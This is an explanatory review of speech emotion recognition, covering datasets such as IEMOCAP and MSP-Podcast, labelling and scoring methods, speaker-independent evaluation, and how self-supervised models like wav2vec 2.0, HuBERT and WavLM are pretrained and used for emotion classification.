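# Self-supervised speech models and speech emotion recognition

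## What does speech emotion recognition measure, and on what data?

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the automatic estimation of a speaker's emotion from a recording of their voice. A recogniser takes a clip, typically a few seconds long, and returns a category such as "angry" or a set of scores. Companies apply it to call-centre recordings, and voice-assistant developers hope to use it to adapt replies to the user's mood. A recording contains both linguistic evidence of emotion (the words) and paralinguistic evidence (how the speaker says them, including pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality).

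Since about 2021, most researchers have built their recognisers on a large model already trained on unlabelled speech, a step called self-supervised pretraining. The model turns audio into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller classifier predicts the emotion from it. The embedding can also contain other information about the speaker, such as identity and gender, so the spread of these models raises privacy concerns. How well the recognisers work depends heavily on what the emotion labels stand for and how researchers count mistakes.

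### Categories and dimensions

In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) divide the field into systems that choose one emotion category from a list and systems that predict scores on three dimensions: arousal (calm to excited), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (submissive to in control).

The lists of emotions vary, but a common short one is anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, took six emotions that some psychologists think are universal across cultures and added neutral and calm. They knew that other psychologists reject the idea of discrete basic emotions, but kept the categories because they are practical for labelling.

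Categories lose detail because cold anger and hot anger get the same label, though they sound quite different and are far apart on the arousal scale. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both category labels and dimensional ratings for the same clips. Annotators pick one main emotion, tick any others they hear, and rate each dimension from 1 to 7 using small cartoon figures that illustrate the scale. The most frequent main emotion becomes the category label, and the average rating on each dimension becomes the score for that dimension.

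### How the scores work

For categories, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of clips that the system labels correctly. The SER literature confusingly calls this weighted accuracy (WA). The name makes sense if accuracy is seen as an average of the recall for each emotion, weighted by its number of clips, where recall is the share of an emotion's clips that the system identifies. Unweighted average recall (UAR), which some papers call unweighted accuracy (UA), is the plain average of these recalls, so every emotion counts equally.

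If a test set has 80 neutral clips and 20 angry ones, a system that always answers "neutral" has a weighted accuracy (WA) of 80 percent. Its recall is 100 percent for neutral and zero for anger, so its unweighted average recall (UAR) is 50 percent, no better than guessing between two classes. A system that always gives the same answer would have a UAR of 25 percent with four classes and 12.5 percent with eight.

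Real speech collections are often at least this lopsided. The podcast corpus, for example, has 79,117 neutral clips and 1,943 fearful ones. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) reports that UAR has been the standard measure since the first public SER competition, the 2009 INTERSPEECH Emotion Challenge. Many papers still report only WA, which is not interchangeable with UAR.

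For dimensions the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). It compares a list of predictions with a list of annotated scores:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. A value of 1 means every prediction equals its annotation. Correlation ignores errors of scale and level, but the CCC penalises both. Suppose the predictions correlate perfectly with the annotations and have the right mean, but only half the spread. With σ₂ = 1 and σ₁ = 0.5, the CCC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the spread is right but every prediction is one standard deviation too high, the CCC is 0.67.

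### Whose emotion the label records

In most acted datasets, the label is the instruction the actor received. For RAVDESS, Livingstone and Russo showed actors a sentence and an emotion on a screen and told them to feel the emotion. The actors could use any technique they had trained in, including method acting, and take as long as they needed to get into the emotional state before speaking. Podcast guests received no such instruction, so labels for podcast speech can only record the emotion that listeners heard.

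*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports whether the labels in 35 datasets are for perceived or intended emotion. All seven "in the wild" datasets have labels for perceived emotion, while 24 of the 28 acted ones have labels only for the emotion the actor meant to express. A recogniser that does well on acted datasets has therefore learned a somewhat different task from one that does well on in-the-wild datasets.

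Neither kind of label measures what the speaker felt. One records an instruction and the other a listener's judgement, and people can sound cheerful when they are miserable. Researchers have commonly assumed that perceived emotion is a good stand-in for intended emotion. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, tested that assumption by asking speakers to assess their own recordings.

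How closely observers' ratings match speakers' own differs between datasets. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) uses 2,411 clips from IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues whose actors had re-watched and rated their own performances. The CCC between the actors' ratings and those of outside observers was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. In MuSE, a collection of monologues whose speakers reported their state at the time, the CCC with observers' averaged ratings was only 0.35 for valence, and there was no agreement on arousal (−0.18). The paper attributes the gap between the datasets to timing, which seems right, because an actor watching a tape is in much the same position as any other viewer. A recogniser trained on observers' labels cannot learn what the observers missed, so even a perfect score would mean only that it predicts what listeners would say.

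Listeners also disagree with one another. For the eight main emotions in the podcast corpus, Busso and colleagues report an agreement (kappa) of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No emotion received a plurality of votes for 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, about 18 percent. Around September 2021 the team noticed signs of bots on its crowdsourcing platform, including whole batches of clips marked "happy", and threw out 430 workers' annotations. It hired students at the University of Texas at Dallas, trained them, and sent them weekly reports on their agreement with the other annotators. 75 students supplied about two thirds of the 1.45 million annotations, so a model trained on this corpus largely learns their judgments.

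Leaving out clips whose emotion listeners disagree on makes the test easier. For years, EmoDB, a set of acted German sentences, included only clips whose emotion at least 80 percent of listeners recognised. That rule removed nearly half of the sad ones. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025), in *EmoDB 2.0*, restored the 281 missing clips and trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the clear ones. It reached a UAR of 0.89 on clear clips from new speakers and 0.83 when the test also included ambiguous ones. Adding ambiguous clips to the training data raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.90.

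The label can also preserve the listeners' disagreement. If one of five listeners hears neutral, two hear anger and two hear sadness, Zhang and colleagues use the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 as a "soft label" and compare the system's probabilities with them. This requires the individual votes, which only five of their 35 datasets provide.

### Six datasets

Six datasets appear repeatedly in the literature. Their reported sizes vary because researchers filter the clips differently. The clip counts below for RAVDESS and MELD come from Zhang and colleagues.

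| Dataset | Source | Speakers | Size | Acted? | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB | Ten German sentences | 10 | 535 clips in the older release, 817 in the full one | Yes | Intended emotion |
| RAVDESS | Two English sentences | 24 | 1,440 speech clips | Yes | Intended emotion |
| IEMOCAP | English dialogues, scripted and improvised | 10 | About 12 hours; 5,531 clips in the common four-class version | Yes | Perceived emotion |
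| MELD | Scenes from the television series *Friends* | 407 | 13,703 clips | Yes | Perceived emotion |
| FAU-AIBO | German children in a staged experiment | 51 | 18,216 chunks, about 9 hours | No | Perceived emotion |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | English podcasts | 3,641 | 267,905 clips, 409 hours | No | Perceived emotion |

EmoDB and RAVDESS are controlled datasets in which every actor speaks the same sentences in every emotion ("Kids are talking by the door" is one of the two in RAVDESS), so the emotion has to be recognized from the voice rather than the words. RAVDESS has 7,356 recordings, but most of them are videos or songs. Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that actors tend to exaggerate emotions, but they defend acted datasets because the expressions are clear and a quiet studio makes it easy to compare methods or add noise in a controlled way.

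IEMOCAP falls somewhere in between. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *IEMOCAP* as a motion-capture database for studying speech and gesture together. It has five sessions, each with one actor and one actress in conversation. Three annotators judged each segment. The commonly used version keeps the neutral, sad, angry and happy clips, counts "excited" clips as "happy", and contains about seven hours of speech.

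Zhang and colleagues classify MELD as "in the wild", whereas Busso, Lotfian and colleagues list it as acted. "Acted" is the better description because MELD's speech comes from a sitcom. The speech is more varied than a studio recording, but professional actors still exaggerate for effect.

FAU-AIBO contains unacted speech from children in a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person operates a machine that the participants believe is autonomous. Five expert raters marked each word for 11 states, which the organisers of the 2009 challenge then grouped into two or five classes. One class is "motherese", the tone adults use with infants, which has no counterpart in the other five datasets. The challenge used data from one school for training and another for testing.

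MSP-Podcast is much larger than the others, and *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (2026) calls it the largest speech emotion dataset to date. Its size comes from an unusual way of selecting clips. Most podcast speech is emotionally flat, so annotating random clips would waste most of the effort. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues instead cut 6,007 podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds, ran existing emotion recognisers over millions of them, and sent mainly the clips flagged as emotional for annotation.

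That brought the neutral share down to about 30 percent. It also means that earlier recognisers helped choose the clips that later ones are trained and compared on. The team used more than 48 selection criteria to reduce this bias, and built a second test set without the selection step. In that set, 46 percent of clips are neutral and the raters' agreement drops to 0.29. Of the corpus's three test sets, it is probably the closest to the speech a deployed system would process, but its labels are the least reliable.

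### Small datasets and hand-crafted features

Until the podcast corpus grew, researchers training deep neural networks to recognise emotion had a few hours of speech from a few dozen people at most. Speech recognition researchers had far more, such as the 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks in LibriSpeech, a standard dataset. *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, 2021) observed that deep networks had brought large gains in recognising words and speakers but only limited gains in recognising emotion, and attributed the difference to the size of the datasets. A network with millions of adjustable weights can fit the seven hours of speech in IEMOCAP by memorising quirks of its ten speakers' voices, which doesn't help it recognise emotion in anyone else's.

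More emotion labels would help, but they are expensive. One competent person can transcribe a clip, but labeling its emotion takes several listeners because there is no single right answer. The MSP-Podcast corpus took ten years to build.

The older remedy was to give the classifier less to learn. Researchers used phonetics to choose which properties of a voice matter, and wrote software to measure them. The best-known short list, the extended Geneva minimalistic acoustic parameter set (eGeMAPS), includes pitch, loudness and the formants, which are the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. It also has three measures of voice quality: jitter (irregular timing from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next), shimmer (the same irregularity in strength) and the ratio of tone to noise. The software takes these measurements many times a second, and researchers feed a classifier either the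 whole sequence or a summary, such as the average pitch and how much it varies.

Such features are easy to interpret, and with little data they can beat richer input. Pepino and colleagues trained the same small network on eGeMAPS features and on spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time and keep much more of the original sound. Average recall was higher with eGeMAPS, at 52.4 against 49.8 percent on IEMOCAP and 57.0 against 44.5 percent on RAVDESS. The network was deliberately simple, and a larger one might have made better use of the spectrograms, though it would also have needed more data. A model trained on a fixed list of features cannot use anything the list leaves out, including the words spoken.

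### Why speakers must not appear on both sides of a split

Researchers test a recogniser on clips held out from its training data. If they choose those clips at random, every IEMOCAP actor ends up in both the training and the test data. The system can then learn how a particular actor expresses anger, which is easier than learning what angry voices have in common but does not help it recognise anger in a new speaker. A speaker-independent split prevents this overlap by keeping all of a speaker's clips in either the training or the test data.

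Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021), in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*, show how much the way the data is split affects accuracy. They fine-tuned the large version of HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model, on IEMOCAP, updating the model's own weights along with those of the classifier on top. Its weighted accuracy (WA) was 79.6 percent with random splits, and 73.0 percent with one speaker held out for testing, one for validation and the other eight used for training. All 14 models that they fine-tuned scored lower when the data was split by speaker, by between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

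Wagner and colleagues first listed the speaker-dependent figure of 79.6 percent in a table of the best IEMOCAP results, most of which came from speaker-independent tests. After another researcher pointed out the problem, they added the speaker-independent figure, 73.0 percent, in brackets. The correction changes the apparent gain from fine-tuning as well as the ranking. A frozen HuBERT-large, whose weights are unchanged after pretraining, scores 67.6 percent in a speaker-independent test. The apparent gain from fine-tuning therefore falls from 12 points to 5.4 when both results are speaker-independent. The text beside the corrected table still refers to a 10 percent boost.

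Other choices also affect the scores. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, collected a dozen published IEMOCAP results from random splits and found that some also used only the improvised dialogues, or left out the "happy" clips and kept the "excited" ones. One network had a published WA of 73.7 percent, but reached only 63.8 percent when they retrained it with the usual four classes and used different speakers for training and testing. They recommend that everyone report at least the results from this setup, testing on each of the ten speakers in turn.

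Even when training and test speakers are kept separate, a system can still use information about the test speakers. Pepino and colleagues rescaled each speaker's features using the average and spread of all that speaker's clips, including those of test speakers. On RAVDESS, this raised average recall from 75.7 to 84.3 percent. The method is legitimate if a product will have many recordings of each user, but the result is little evidence of how well the system would handle a voice it hears for the first time.

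Having the same speakers in the training and test data still inflates accuracy. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rebuilt seven recognisers from five papers and tested each with and without shared speakers on RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE, a British set with only four speakers. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points without shared speakers. The largest drop was for a convolutional network on SAVEE, from 88.1 to 25.0 percent, when guessing would give 14.3 percent.

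Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the losses to memorised speakers, but near-duplicate clips also contributed. Four of the seven recognisers came from papers that made altered copies of the clips, for example by shifting the pitch, before splitting the data. The leaky test therefore contained near-duplicates of training clips, which the speaker-independent test removed along with the familiar voices. An older type of network trained without such copies still lost at least 19 points on every dataset, so memorised speakers do account for some of the loss. Among the systems that had initially scored well, the one that lost least used a frozen wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised model. It lost 6.9 points on EmoDB and 14.0 on RAVDESS, but it was also trained without altered copies, which makes its lead over the others look larger than it is.

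## How do wav2vec 2.0 and its successors learn from unlabelled speech?

During pretraining, models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn to predict something about hidden parts of a recording from the parts that remain. To predict well, a model has to learn which sounds tend to follow one another and how a voice changes from moment to moment. Researchers developed these models mainly for speech recognition. The models have nearly the same architecture and differ mostly in what they predict and how much audio they learn from.

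### From waveform to frames

A 16 kHz recording is a list of 16,000 numbers per second, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. The network introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) takes this list as input, without first computing a spectrogram or measuring pitch. Its first part is a convolutional encoder with seven layers of small filters that slide along the signal. The first layer moves 5 samples at a time and each of the other six moves 2 steps at a time, so the encoder produces one output, or frame, for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, which is 50 frames a second. The paper gives the rate as 49 Hz, presumably because each frame covers 400 samples (25 milliseconds) and only 49 of these overlapping windows fit completely inside one second.

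Each frame is a list of 512 numbers that depend only on its own 25 milliseconds of sound, usually a fragment of a vowel or consonant. The second part of the network, a transformer, adds context. Each transformer layer recomputes every frame as a weighted mixture of all the frames in the clip, with weights that depend on what the frames contain. The base model has 12 of these layers, 768 numbers per frame and about 95 million parameters. The large model has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per frame and about 317 million parameters.

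During pretraining, the procedure replaces some frames with a fixed "mask" vector before they reach the transformer. It picks 6.5 percent of the frames at random as starting points and masks each of them along with the nine that follow. These spans can overlap. A frame stays visible only if neither it nor any of the nine frames before it is a starting point. The probability of this is about 0.935¹⁰, or 51 percent, so the procedure masks about 49 percent of frames. A span of ten frames lasts about 200 milliseconds, longer than most single speech sounds. Masking isolated frames would make the task too easy, because neighbouring frames are so similar that the network could nearly copy the answer from them.

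### Picking the right code

wav2vec 2.0 predicts a simplified version of each hidden frame. A component called a quantiser takes the encoder's output for that frame, from before the masking, and converts it into a code. The quantiser has two codebooks, each with 320 learned vectors. It chooses one vector from each and combines them, so there are 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible codes. An all-or-nothing choice would block the error signals that train the network, so the quantiser uses a randomised approximation called the Gumbel softmax.

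In one experiment in the original paper, a network trained to predict the encoder's detailed output instead of codes was worse at speech recognition. The paper attributes this to traces of the speaker and background noise in the detailed targets, which make the right answer easier to find without learning much about speech. Using codes for the transformer's input as well as its targets also made the model worse, so wav2vec 2.0 gives the transformer the encoder's detailed output and uses codes only as targets.

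For each masked frame, the network has to pick the true code out of 101 candidates. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

Loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / κ) ]

Here c is the transformer's output at the masked frame and q is the true code. The sum runs over q and 100 distractors, which are codes from other masked frames of the same recording. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature κ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction in brackets is the probability the network assigns to the true code. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

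Suppose the transformer's output has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true code and 0.2 with each of the 100 distractors. With a temperature of 0.1, the numerator is exp(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2,981, and the distractors add 100 × exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 739, to the denominator. The true code therefore gets a probability of 2,981 / 3,720, or about 0.80, and the loss is about 0.22. With a temperature of 1, its probability would be less than 2 percent. A network that cannot tell the candidates apart gives each of them a probability of 1/101, for a loss of about 4.6.

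A second term in the loss encourages the quantiser to use all its codebook entries about equally often. Without it, the quantiser could use only a handful of codes, and the network would learn very little from telling them apart.

### Cluster labels, added noise and a slow teacher

wav2vec 2.0 has to learn its codes and its predictions at the same time, which makes the training delicate. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, separated the two jobs. They first computed 39 standard measurements for each frame, which describe the broad shape of the sound spectrum and how it is changing. A simple clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the frames into 100 groups, and the group number became the frame's label. The network's task was to predict the labels of the masked frames, with an ordinary classification loss and no distractors.

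These first labels are crude, so Hsu and colleagues repeated the process. They took the output of the first model's sixth transformer layer, sorted it into 500 clusters, and trained a second model on the new labels. The larger versions of HuBERT used labels from the ninth layer of that second model. At the reported speed, both rounds of training for the base model would take about 62 hours on 32 graphics processors.

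The clusters need not match the vowels and consonants of any language. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than correctness, because if the clustering always splits one vowel into two groups, the network can still learn where each version occurs. They count errors only on masked frames, because a loss on visible frames would mostly teach the network to imitate the clustering algorithm.

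Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, kept HuBERT's cluster labels but mixed noise or a second speaker into 20 percent of the training clips, over up to half of each clip's length. The second voice could be up to 5 decibels louder or quieter than the first. The labels still came from the clean original, so the network had to identify the main voice and ignore the rest. They also changed how the transformer accounts for the distance between frames, and trained two of the three versions on more varied audio, adding podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings to the usual audiobooks.

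Chen and colleagues' comparison only partly supports their hope that the mixing would help the model represent speaker identity. When they trained the base model without it, the error in working out who spoke when in a conversation rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Accuracy in identifying single speakers hardly changed (84.5 against 84.4 percent), and emotion recognition fell by only 0.4 points. Training on more audio seems to have helped more. The Base+ version, which is the same size but learned from 94,000 hours instead of 960, identified 89.4 percent of speakers, although it also trained for more than twice as many steps and used better cluster labels.

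In *data2vec*, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) dropped codes and clusters. They use two copies of the network, a teacher that processes the complete clip and a student that processes the masked one. At each masked frame, the student is trained to reproduce the average output of the teacher's top eight layers (out of 12 in the base model), and the loss is the squared difference between the two.

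Only the student learns from its errors. The teacher's weights follow the student's through a moving average:

Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

Here Δ is the teacher's weights and θ is the student's. The value of τ rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 over the first 30,000 updates and then stays there. At 0.999, each update moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way towards the student's. If the student's weights stayed fixed, closing half the gap would take about 690 updates at 0.999 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. The teacher therefore changes quickly at first, when both networks are still close to random, and more slowly once they have learned something useful.

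If both networks produced the same constant output for every frame, the student's predictions would be perfect but the model would be useless. Baevski and colleagues found this kind of collapse more likely for speech than for text or images, because neighbouring speech frames are very similar. They counter it by rescaling the targets within each clip, which forces the targets to vary.

The teacher's output for a frame depends on the whole clip, so the same vowel can have a different target in each sentence, whereas a cluster label is the same for every frame in the cluster. When Baevski and colleagues let the teacher use only part of the clip, the models recognised speech less well. With the full clip and only ten minutes of transcribed speech for fine-tuning, the base model got 12.3 percent of words wrong on a standard test, against 15.6 percent for wav2vec 2.0 and 15.3 percent for HuBERT.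 The advantage disappeared with more data. The large versions of all three, fine-tuned on 960 hours, had error rates between 3.6 and 3.7 percent. The choice of training task may therefore matter less than the existence of this many methods suggests, at least for transcription. emotion2vec, a later model pretrained on emotional speech, also uses a student and a teacher.

### From 960 hours to 436,000

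*XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept the wav2vec 2.0 task but enlarged the data to 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. In the table below, slashes separate the versions of each model, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hours of pretraining audio | Prediction for each masked frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 95 / 317 | 960 / 60,000 | The true code among 100 distractors |
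| HuBERT | 95 / 317 / 964 | 960 / 60,000 / 60,000 | A cluster label |
| WavLM | 95 / 95 / 317 | 960 / 94,000 / 94,000 | The clean speech's cluster label |
| data2vec | Similar to wav2vec 2.0 | 960 / 60,000 | The average of the teacher's top layers |
| XLS-R | 317 / 965 / 2,162 | 436,000 for all three | The true code among 100 distractors |

The 960 hours are LibriSpeech, and the 60,000 hours are Libri-Light. Both come from the same source of English audiobooks that volunteers read aloud, so the smaller models and several of the larger ones learned from people reading prepared text, most of them presumably calm. WavLM's additions make its training data more varied, but about two thirds of the audio still comes from Libri-Light.

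XLS-R's training data is also very unevenly spread across languages. Recordings of the European Parliament in 23 languages make up 85 percent of the hours. English has 69,493 hours, Hindi has 65, and 88 of the 128 languages have less than 100 each. Babu and colleagues compensate by sampling each language in proportion to the square root of its share of the data. If all the data were in one collection, English clips would appear about 33 times as often as Hindi ones during training, instead of more than 1,000 times. They apply the same rule to the five collections to keep parliamentary speeches from dominating. The few Hindi recordings are then repeated many times, but this doesn't add the voices and situations missing from them.

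### Why pitch and tone can survive

None of these tasks trains a network to recognise emotion, but the architecture does not force the network to discard everything except the words, even though a model built for transcription might be expected to do so. Each layer of the base model produces 768 numbers per frame at 50 frames per second, or 38,400 numbers per second. The waveform has only 16,000 per second, so there is plenty of room for information unrelated to the words.

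The training task also somewhat rewards using that room. All the distractors in wav2vec 2.0 come from the same recording as the true code, so anything constant throughout the recording, such as the microphone or the speaker's identity, cannot separate the true code from the distractors on its own. Pitch and loudness change within a recording, and with 102,400 codes for the roughly 40 speech sounds of English, the same vowel at two pitches could get two different codes. Constant properties could still help indirectly, since the exact sound of a hidden vowel depends on whose voice it is. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the network learns to use these properties.

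Measuring what the layers contain gives more direct evidence. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch and saved copies of the models during training. For each layer of each copy, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict some property of the speech from that layer's output alone. If a probe can predict the pitch of speakers it was not trained on, the layer must contain information about pitch.

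Probes on the lowest layers could detect pitch almost from the start of pretraining. They explained about 82 percent of its variation after 10,000 updates, and by the end they explained 89 percent for HuBERT and 92 percent for wav2vec 2.0. Phonemes, the sound units that distinguish words, took far longer to learn. Scores for identifying them rose from 0.18 out of 1 to 0.76 and 0.83 for the two models. The network seems to get pitch from the waveform itself but has to learn to represent phonemes.

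The middle layers retained less information about exact pitch as training went on. In wav2vec 2.0, probes of these layers explained only 68 to 77 percent of the variation in pitch. However, probes could detect whether a voice was high or low relative to that speaker's usual pitch about equally well in every layer, and slightly better in the middle ones. Relative pitch may be more useful for recognising emotion, because it helps distinguish a raised voice from a naturally high one. But the speakers were reading unemotional sentences, and a probe can detect information that an emotion classifier might never use.

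It is less clear whether other vocal cues survive. Baevski and colleagues rescale each waveform to the same average strength before it enters data2vec, so the network can represent changes in loudness within a clip but not the clip's overall loudness. This removes one sign of shouting, though overall loudness is a poor guide when the microphone's distance is unknown. Jitter and shimmer could in principle survive, because a 25-millisecond frame of a voice at 100 Hz contains two and a half vibrations of the vocal folds. In *On the Utility of Self-supervised Models for Prosody-related Tasks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested 15 self-supervised models on three tasks that depend on prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Thirteen beat the baseline on all three, and the models also reconstructed the prosody of a clip well.

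Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts appears to make its final layer less useful for recognising emotion. Pepino and colleagues compared the ordinary model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to transcribe speech. When they fed the final layer's output to an emotion classifier, average recall on IEMOCAP was 58.5 percent for the ordinary version and 44.6 percent for the transcription version. They suspect that fine-tuning discarded pitch and other cues that matter little for transcription. They did not measure pitch directly, but a 14-point drop is hard to explain unless that layer had lost information useful for recognising emotion.

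### Frozen models and weighted layers

Researchers who train an emotion classifier on a frozen model must choose which layer to use. In wav2vec 2.0, the training task pushes the final layer to resemble the simplified codes. The doctoral thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the model behaves like an autoencoder, a network that transforms its input and then works back towards it. The middle layers can therefore hold the most useful information. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in other speech models and in image models.

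The best layer also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that in the base versions of HuBERT and WavLM, the bottom layers contribute most to identifying speakers and the top layers most to recognising words. The choice of training labels can also change which layers hold the information. Tanibata and colleagues found that phonemes were most readable in layer 5 of HuBERT's first-round model, but in layer 9 of the second-round model after the same number of updates.

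The usual solution is to let the classifier choose. Pepino and colleagues combine the encoder's output and those of the 12 transformer layers into a weighted average:

f = Σ αᵢfᵢ / Σ αᵢ

Here fᵢ is the output of layer i and αᵢ is its weight. All 13 weights start at 1, and training adjusts them along with the classifier. A small network then processes each averaged frame. Averaging its outputs over the frames gives one list of numbers for the whole clip, and the last layer computes the emotion probabilities from that list. On IEMOCAP, this method raised average recall to 67.2 percent, from 58.5 percent with the final layer alone. The middle layers received the largest weights, and the weights barely changed when Pepino and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts.

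*SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark that compares pretrained speech models on many tasks, made a weighted sum of layers its standard method. Its deliberately simple emotion classifier averages the frames and applies a single linear layer. With four emotions and 768 numbers per frame, the classifier has 3,076 weights, plus 13 for the layers, so even a few hours of labelled speech can be enough to train it. The simplicity also makes the comparison fairer, because a powerful classifier could compensate for a weak model. The learned weights do not always reflect a layer's importance, since a layer with small numbers can receive a large weight only to compensate for their scale. Chen and colleagues correct for this before comparing layers.

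*Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) also makes embeddings without any labels, by averaging WavLM's output over time, using either the last layer alone or all layers weighted equally. For WavLM Large, this gives 1,024 numbers per clip, whatever the clip's length. Anyone with the recording can compute these numbers once, store them, and later train classifiers on them for other purposes.

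### Fine-tuning

Wagner and colleagues' fine-tuned recogniser is typical. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reuses it to add emotion to a translation system. Wagner and colleagues froze the convolutional encoder, updated the transformer, and added on top an average over time, one hidden layer, and three outputs for arousal, dominance and valence. Hsu and colleagues also freeze the encoder when they fine-tune HuBERT for transcription, probably because turning a waveform into frames is much the same for any task.

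Updating the transformer, rather than freezing it, lets the model strengthen cues that pretraining captured only weakly. But training then adjusts hundreds of millions of weights on what may be a few hours of emotional speech, so the model is again at risk of memorising the speakers. Each task also needs its own full copy of the model.

A compromise is to freeze the original weights, then add and train a small number of new ones. *Adapters* are narrow extra layers inside each transformer layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead corrects an existing table of weights by adding the product of two much thinner tables. *PEFT for Speech* (2024) compares such methods on HuBERT across six tasks, including emotion recognition, and combines them with the weighted average over layers. In some of its experiments, the thin tables are two numbers wide, so adapting a 768-by-768 table means training 3,072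 numbers instead of 589,824.

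## How much does pretraining improve emotion recognition?

Pretraining improves emotion recognition considerably. Pretrained models beat short lists of hand-crafted features by a wide margin and the best older neural networks by a smaller one. They help far more with valence than with arousal or dominance. These results date from 2021 and 2022, when wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were new to the field. Much of the work since then has tried to reach similar accuracy with less computation.

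### One classifier, several inputs

In 2021, Pepino and colleagues trained the same small network on several kinds of input. They kept the base version of wav2vec 2.0 frozen and trained the network five times on each kind of input, from different random starts. On IEMOCAP, they tested on one session at a time and trained on the others. On RAVDESS, they merged "calm" with "neutral", trained on the first 20 actors and tested on the last few. The table gives average recall (UAR) in percent.

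| Input to the classifier | IEMOCAP, 4 emotions | RAVDESS, 7 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| eGeMAPS | 52.4 | 57.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, convolutional encoder only | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0, final layer | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Transcription version, final layer | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Transcription version, all layers | 63.8 | 68.7 |

With all its layers, wav2vec 2.0 is 14.8 points better than eGeMAPS on IEMOCAP and 27.3 points better on RAVDESS. Part of that gain comes from the convolutional encoder. Its frames and the spectrogram's both cover 25 milliseconds with no wider context. Recall is still higher with the encoder's output than with the spectrogram, by 10.5 points on IEMOCAP and 20.9 points on RAVDESS. Pretraining therefore produces better descriptions of short sounds even before the transformer adds context.

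These margins overstate the progress because the classifier makes poor use of simple features. It averages over the frames and ignores their order. Pepino and colleagues also list the results of earlier networks that other researchers trained from scratch on IEMOCAP with the same test setup. The best had an average recall of 60.7 percent. With the kind of normalisation those researchers used, wav2vec 2.0 reached 65.8 percent, so its lead over the best older network was about 5 points, not 15. The RAVDESS margin is larger, but it rests on so few test actors that a different choice of actors could change it noticeably.

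The scores in the table are all higher because each speaker's features were rescaled separately. When Pepino and colleagues rescaled with the average and spread of the whole training set instead, recall with all layers fell by 8.6 points on RAVDESS but only 1.4 points on IEMOCAP, to 65.8 percent. The effect is probably larger on RAVDESS because its actors all speak the same two sentences, so once normalisation has removed much of the difference between voices, most of the remaining variation is in emotion. IEMOCAP clips also differ in their words.

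Adding eGeMAPS to wav2vec 2.0 raised recall by 0.5 points on IEMOCAP and 1.8 on RAVDESS. Pepino and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 lacks some of the prosodic information needed for emotion recognition. The evidence for this is weak, since both gains are about the size of the differences between training runs.

### Middle layers and transcription models

Pepino and colleagues suggest that the middle layers receive the largest weights because they have gathered enough context from the rest of the clip but have not specialised in the pretraining task. Later measurements support this. Tanibata and colleagues trained probes to detect lexical stress (which syllable of a word the speaker emphasises). In wav2vec 2.0, the probe scored 0.88 out of 1 in layer 8 but only 0.64 in the top two layers. Scores for identifying phonemes also peaked in layer 8, at 0.83, and fell to 0.69 in the last layer.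 The stress test used less than five minutes of speech, but both results suggest that the top layers lose information about how a word was spoken and which sounds it contained.

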